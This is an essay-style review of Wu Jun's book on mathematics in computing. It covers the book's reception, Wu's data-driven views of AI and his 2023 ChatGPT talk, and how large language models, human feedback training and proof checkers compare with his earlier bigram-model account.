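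The comparison with Bayesian networks helps readers who have finished the earlier chapters, because it presents the neural network as one more statistical model trained on data, but it plays down a real difference. The nodes in a Bayesian network stand for things such as rain and wet grass, so an engineer can read off how likely rain is to make the grass wet and can reason back from wet grass to rain. The nodes in the middle layers of a neural network have no assigned meaning of this kind.

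Wu also thought neural networks were poor at handling sequences. He wrote that they could recognise one character or sound at a time, and were best used to estimate the numbers inside a probabilistic model, which would then work out the whole sentence. Speech engineers commonly divided the work this way, but his advice was soon out of date. In 2014, the year of the second edition, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google published a neural network that translated whole sentences from English into French.

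### Prizes, sales and readers

The first edition won the Wenjin award, according to the publisher's blurb. An author biography also mentions the China Good Book award and a national prize for outstanding publications, but it lists them for Wu's books as a group, so it doesn't show that this book won either.

The English publisher put sales of the Chinese book at more than 600,000 copies by 2018. If that is right, it sold about 100,000 copies a year, which is remarkable for a book with formulas in it. The claims about the blog are harder to reconcile. According to the Chinese blurb, the series received over a million clicks, while the English publisher says Wu's blogs had "more than 2 million followers" between 2006 and 2010. A million clicks would average about 53,000 for each of the first nineteen articles, and some readers surely clicked on several. The larger figure may cover other posts,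 but it counts followers rather than clicks, and the publisher does not explain how they were counted.

There is little evidence that Chinese schools, universities or companies taught from the book. Sichuan University's library recommended the second edition to its readers because mathematics had come to seem remote from daily life, even as communication and shopping increasingly depended on it. The recommendation shows that the library thought students would enjoy the book, but not that any course used it.

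Sun, a data scientist, first read the book as a first-year student in 2012 and was not impressed, because he had no grounding in the field. When he reread it in 2020, after two years in the job, he finished it in three days and regretted not having gone deeper the first time. The publisher recommends the book to non-specialists, and Sun's experience, though only one reader's, counts against that recommendation.

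### The reviews

The English reviews were friendly, but the reviewers disagreed somewhat about whom the book was for. Dieter Riebesehl, writing in zbMATH, saw a book for the layman whose 29 chapters could be read independently, and thought it might be "quite valuable" to people curious about how companies like Google achieve their performance. His comments come from extracts chosen by Wu's English publisher, which may have left out any reservations. A reviewer writing for statisticians recommended the book to professionals in statistics and computing, and thought readers needed basic calculus, statistics and computer science to follow it.

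The most useful review is Cook's (2018) *The Beauty of Mathematics in Computer Science*, written for the Mathematical Association of America. Cook, a consultant in data privacy, had expected the book to cover mathematics from all over computer science, such as Euler's theorem in cryptography and Fibonacci numbers in sorting. He suggested "Applications of Probability to Natural Language Processing" as a better title. He is right about the subject, since most chapters deal with language or search, but he is a little hard on Wu about the mathematics, since the book also has chapters on Boolean algebra, graph theory and matrices. The Chinese title is broader still, as it does not mention computer science.

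Cook also found that the book treats no topic in great depth. He did not consider this a failure, because Wu says in the book that blog readers had asked for more technical detail and that he would leave it to others. Cook valued Wu's experience. He thought the Chinese examples would particularly interest readers who knew only Western languages, and he trusted the account of search engines because Wu had built them. His description of Wu as a research scientist at Google was out of date, since by 2014 Wu had left, worked for the Chinese internet company Tencent and become a full-time venture investor.

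## Wu Jun's views of AI from big data to large language models

### Intelligence as a problem of data

In 《智能时代》 (*The Age of Intelligence*, 2016), Wu extended his argument about language to machine intelligence as a whole. He argued that engineers should stop asking how a person would solve a problem and instead turn it into a problem of data. With enough data and computing power and a suitable mathematical model, a machine can then do things that seem to need intelligence. One preface to the book, evidently by someone else since it refers to "Mr. Wu", places this idea in a four-stage history of science: experiment, theory such as Newton's laws, computer simulation, and discovery from large collections of data.

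Wu used the recent example of AlphaGo, the program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. He attributed its strength to hundreds of thousands of games between good players, and to algorithms that were mostly decades old but now ran on many machines. The next version, AlphaGo Zero (2017), weakened his point about data, because it started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. It still learned from data, but it generated the data itself. This works in Go because the rules determine who has won, whereas translation has no such rules for deciding whether a result is good.

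Wu explains why machines need not think as people do by comparing early AI researchers to inventors who watched birds and strapped on wings. The Wright brothers succeeded by using aerodynamics, without imitating the way birds flap. The comparison shows that engineers don't have to copy nature, but it fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because aerodynamics is a theory of flight. Its counterpart would be a theory of language, which Wu says engineers don't need. He would presumably answer that probability and information theory fill that role.

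In the book, Wu also recommends looking for correlations before causes. By his figures, developing a drug from an understanding of the disease takes about 20 years and $2 billion. The United States has some 5,000 prescription drugs and people suffer from some 10,000 diseases, so he suggests searching medical records for existing drugs that also help with other diseases. He says Stanford researchers found in this way that a heart drug worked against a stomach disease, and that bringing such a drug to patients takes three years and $100 million. But 5,000 drugs and 10,000 diseases make 50 million pairs. Even if no drug helped with any other disease, a test that mistakes chance for a real effect once in a thousand times would produce about 50,000 false leads. Wu accepts that clinical trials, which test cause and effect, have to follow.

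In 2016, Wu saw the danger as economic. He expected machines to destroy jobs faster than societies could replace them. He predicted that only about 2 per cent of people would benefit at first, and advised readers to join that group.

### Hilbert's tenth problem and the limits of AI

The third edition of *The Beauty of Mathematics* (2020) ends with a chapter on what AI cannot do. Wu argues that many questions are not mathematical, that some mathematical problems have no general method of solution, and that others have one but would take more time or memory than any real computer has. He says AI can solve only a small part of the remaining problems, so he thinks people worry too much that it will become all-powerful.

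His main example is the tenth of the 23 problems that the German mathematician David Hilbert posed in 1900. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Hilbert's 10th Problem and the Limits of Computation* (2025), it is one of ten that mathematicians generally accept as resolved. Hilbert wanted a procedure to determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. For example, x² + y² = z² has the solution 3, 4, 5, while x² = 2 has none.

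No such procedure exists, and the proof relies on a result of Alan Turing's from 1936. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program eventually stops. A programmer could then write a program D that applies H to D's own code, runs for ever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that it won't. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed the proof that every program has a matching equation, which has a whole-number solution exactly when the program stops. A general test for whether equations have whole-number solutions would therefore also determine whether any program stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

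The theorem rules out a single method for deciding all equations, but it does not imply that any particular equation is beyond a machine. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland used more than a million hours of computer time to find three whole numbers, each with 17 digits, whose cubes add up to 42. Mathematicians had been looking for such numbers since the 1950s. The theorem also does not give people an advantage over machines, since nobody has shown that a person could decide every equation. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see truths that a given formal system cannot prove. But people can be sure of those truths only if they know that the system contains no contradiction, and often they do not know this.

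Much of what AI does also falls outside the theorem because nobody requires it to be right every time. A translation program is useful if it handles most sentences well, and Wu's own bigram model was only an approximation.

The mathematics of 2026 shows how little can be inferred from the theorem about single problems. In *菲尔兹奖得主邓煜谈AI数学证明*, Deng Yu (2026), a Fields medallist at the University of Chicago, discussed more than 700 papers on over 300 problems, released on 6 October by an AI company he did not name. He had looked at several of them and considered a good part of the work to be major advances. A month earlier, the company had released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof concerned a version of the equations with an external force, which is part of one of the Millennium Prize problems.

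If a statement has a proof in a given formal system, a program that lists every possible proof in order of length will eventually find it. This can take too long to be practical, so a machine needs to search well. Deng names two advantages of AI: it can draw on techniques from every field of mathematics, and it loses little when an attempt fails. A person may spend months on an idea that doesn't work, while thousands of AI agents can try different ideas at once. The most important step in Wu's chapter in practice is therefore the last one, from what a computer could do in reasonable time to what AI can do. How much AI can do depends on the state of the technology, and no theorem about undecidability determines it.

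### The ChatGPT talk of April 2023

On 3 April 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wu gave a livestreamed talk to calm people down. According to 21CTO's *Why ChatGPT Isn't a New Revolution*, a condensed account of the talk on a site for programmers, he began with Columbus, who knew that a lunar eclipse was coming and used it to frighten Jamaicans into giving him food. Wu said that people are easily frightened by something when they don't know how it works.

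He said ChatGPT is a language model of the kind Fred Jelinek's group at IBM first developed in 1972. He attributed its power to computing power, huge amounts of text and better training methods, and said the underlying mathematics had stayed the same. ChatGPT is indeed related to IBM's models, but 1972 is a little early, since by Jelinek's own account the group began to estimate the probabilities of real English sentences only around 1978.

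As a demonstration, Wu showed two Tang-style poems generated by a program that took about two days to write. The program split old poems into groups of characters and combined them into probable sequences. dbaplus Community's *Why ChatGPT Isn't a New Revolution*, another account of the talk, explains that this worked because a Tang poem has a fixed form. Wu thought ChatGPT did well at weekly reports and financial news for the same reason. He also pointed out that by 2014 Google had a system that could explain why the sky is blue.

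Some of his other claims were wrong or exaggerated. He said Americans had largely stopped talking about ChatGPT, though OpenAI had released GPT-4 less than three weeks before, and he compared the excitement in China to earlier crazes for blockchain and the metaverse. He also said training such a model used as much electricity as 3,000 Teslas driving 200,000 miles each. At roughly 0.27 kilowatt-hours a mile, that is about 160 gigawatt-hours. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, from which ChatGPT descends, used 1.3 gigawatt-hours, less than a hundredth of that.

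Wu told viewers that people who merely repackage existing information, such as many makers of short videos, had reason to worry, but that people who produce original work did not. He said that ChatGPT, like a parrot, assembles its answers from existing text and creates no new knowledge. His own poems show a weakness in this argument, because a program can combine existing pieces into new lines. The proofs of 2026 are much stronger evidence against it, because they settled open questions.

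Deng's description of those proofs partly supports Wu's point. He said that most of them rest on techniques and insights mathematicians already had, which the AI combined cleverly or developed into new ones. Others follow human ideas directly. Several mathematicians had reported giving an AI model their ideas and finding very similar proofs among those released a few weeks later. So the AI depended heavily on human work, but mathematicians also depend on earlier work, and a theorem still counts as new if its proof uses known techniques. It is unclear whether Wu would still make the parrot comparison in 2026.

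The accounts of the talk mention risks involving jobs, energy and speculators, but not the risk of people losing control of AI. Less than two weeks before the talk, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, partly because of that risk.

### From word pairs to GPT-3

How far ChatGPT supports the argument of 2006 depends on what has changed since the bigram model. Yuan (2024), in *ChatGPT 等大模型的语言处理机制及其理论蕴涵*, explains the newer models to linguists. Yuan Yulin, who teaches at the University of Macau and Peking University, starts from the product of conditional probabilities that Wu gave in his first article. Large language models still use it, but where the bigram model looks back one word, GPT-3 takes account of up to 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

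| | Bigram model | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Text that affects the next word | One word | Up to 2,048 tokens |
| Form in which the program stores a word | An entry in a table | A list of 12,288 numbers |
| Parameters | 25 million for 5,000 words | 175 billion |
| Source of the parameters | Counting | Repeated small corrections |

No table of counts could cover stretches of text that long, so GPT-3 calculates the probabilities from the text each time, using two main techniques.

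One is the word vector, the list of numbers that stands for a word. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so what the program has learned about "electrician" also affects its predictions for "plumber". Fernando Pereira used 16 word classes to handle unseen word pairs in much the same way when he answered Chomsky, but word vectors make far finer distinctions. Differences between vectors also carry information. Google's researchers took the vector for "biggest", subtracted "big" and added "small", and the word nearest to the result was "smallest".

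The other device, attention, lets each word draw on the earlier words that matter to it. Yuan's example is "John wants his bank to cash the". The program calculates a query vector for "his", which amounts to a request for a male person, and compares it with a key vector for each word so far. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives a score for each word. It then turns the scores s into weights that add up to one:

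weight of word i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

If "John" scores 4, "wants" 1 and "his" itself 0, "John" receives 94 per cent of the weight, and the program adds mostly information about John to the vector for "his". GPT-3 has 96 such attention heads in each of its 96 layers, so it performs this operation 9,216 times for every word it predicts. Between the attention steps, ordinary neural-network layers process each word separately. These layers contain about 116 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

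A bigram model predicts each word from the previous word alone, so it will probably continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "the". Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, traced how GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, arrives at "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others keep the model from repeating it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

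The network learned all of this without hand-written rules, by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which itself supplies the right answer. In this respect, large language models support what Wu wrote in 2006 more fully than anything available at the time. But they do not support his belief that a correct model is simple in form, because although the training objective is simple, a network with 175 billion parameters looks more like Ptolemy's circles than Kepler's ellipse.

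### Human feedback and proof checkers

A program trained only to continue text may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. For ChatGPT, OpenAI therefore added a stage in which people compared the program's answers. OpenAI trained a second network to predict their preferences, then trained the program to give answers that this network scored highly. According to Programmer DD's *Why ChatGPT Sparks Panic and What Its Real Technical Foundations Are*, Wu mentioned these reviewers in his talk but didn't count them among the main reasons for ChatGPT's success.

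They probably deserved a place there. In tests that OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with this extra training to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times as large. Human judgements are data too, so the data-driven view can accommodate the result. But people produced these judgements for training, whereas Wu's corpora consisted of newspapers and letters written for other reasons.

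Hand-written rules have also returned, now as a way to check a model's answers during training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, on mathematical problems with known answers and used simple rules to check the results. The model generated many attempts, and training made the successful ones more likely. As with AlphaGo Zero, a machine can generate its own training material if a reliable rule can distinguish success from failure.

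Proof checkers are the strictest form of this. A mathematician or an AI writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad using a neural network to propose steps and Lean to check them.

Wu argued that experts could never write enough rules to cover a language. Logic does not have this problem, because its rules are few and mathematicians agree on them. His argument still holds for grammar, but the broader claim that hand-written rules do not produce machine intelligence no longer fits how AI does mathematics.

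### What Chinese linguists make of the models

Yuan accepts most of the data-driven view and tells fellow linguists to learn from the models rather than find fault with them. He tested ChatGPT on pairs of sentences such as "Pete envies Martin because he is very successful" and the same sentence with "unsuccessful". It correctly took "he" to be Martin in the first and Pete in the second, although linguists still disagree about what rules govern such pronouns. He concludes that language is more predictable and simpler in structure than formal grammar suggests, and that children may learn it by analogy, without the inborn universal grammar that Chomsky proposes.

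Yuan goes too far when he says that a computer cannot run a grammar of Chomsky's kind. Programmers have written parsers for such grammars since the 1960s, though those parsers lacked coverage. The conclusion about children is also weaker than it looks. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, while a child of 13 has probably heard fewer than 100 million words. The success of the models shows that a learner can acquire grammar without inborn rules if it has thousands of times as many words as a child hears. It does not show whether a child could do so from what a child hears, which is what Chomsky's argument is about.

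Zhan Weidong of Peking University has measured the models' progress. Zhan (2025), in *理论或会散场 数据永不落幕*, reports results on 100 questions that ask which of several near-synonyms fits a Chinese sentence. In 78 questions one word is right, in 18 more than one is, and in four none is:

| | One right word (78) | Several (18) | None (4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, 2018 | 73.45 | 13.35 | 3.45 | 90.25 |
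| ChatGPT-3.5, January 2023 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| ChatGPT-4, November 2023 | 66 | 4 | 0 | 70 |
| OpenAI's o3, June 2025 | 78 | 5 | 2 | 85 |
| DeepSeek R1, June 2025 | 75 | 6 | 3 | 84 |

Zhan says the best models have reached human level, which is true on a more lenient score that evidently gives partial credit. By 2025 o3 always chose the right word when there was only one, which native speakers did not, but when several words were acceptable it found them all in only five of 18 cases. Picking the best word and knowing which words are acceptable are different abilities, just as probability and grammaticality are different properties of a sentence.

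His other tests are harder for the models. The Chinese construction 连…都, roughly "even", presents something as the least likely case. If someone asks whether graduates with a master's degree have trouble finding academic jobs, "even those with doctorates do" is a good answer, because it implies that those with master's degrees have more trouble still. It is a poor answer if the question is about graduates with doctorates. All ten models that Zhan tested accepted the poor answer, and most rejected the good one. He used only four questions on this construction, and newer models may do better. Still, it is a clear case of models failing to learn, from enormous amounts of text, a condition that linguists can state in a sentence.

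Zhan nevertheless agrees with Wu about method. He writes that AI learns language from data, not from linguistic theory, and that linguists who want to influence it should supply better data. His essay *语言学与人工智能* ("Linguistics and AI") is more even in its praise of systems built on expert knowledge and large language models. The former cover too little of the language, but people can follow how they reach an answer. Large language models cover far more text than any linguist could read, but provide almost no explanation of it. The Redwood researchers needed 25 pages to account for a single word, "Mary", in a model much smaller than GPT-3. Zhan expects later systems to combine the two approaches.
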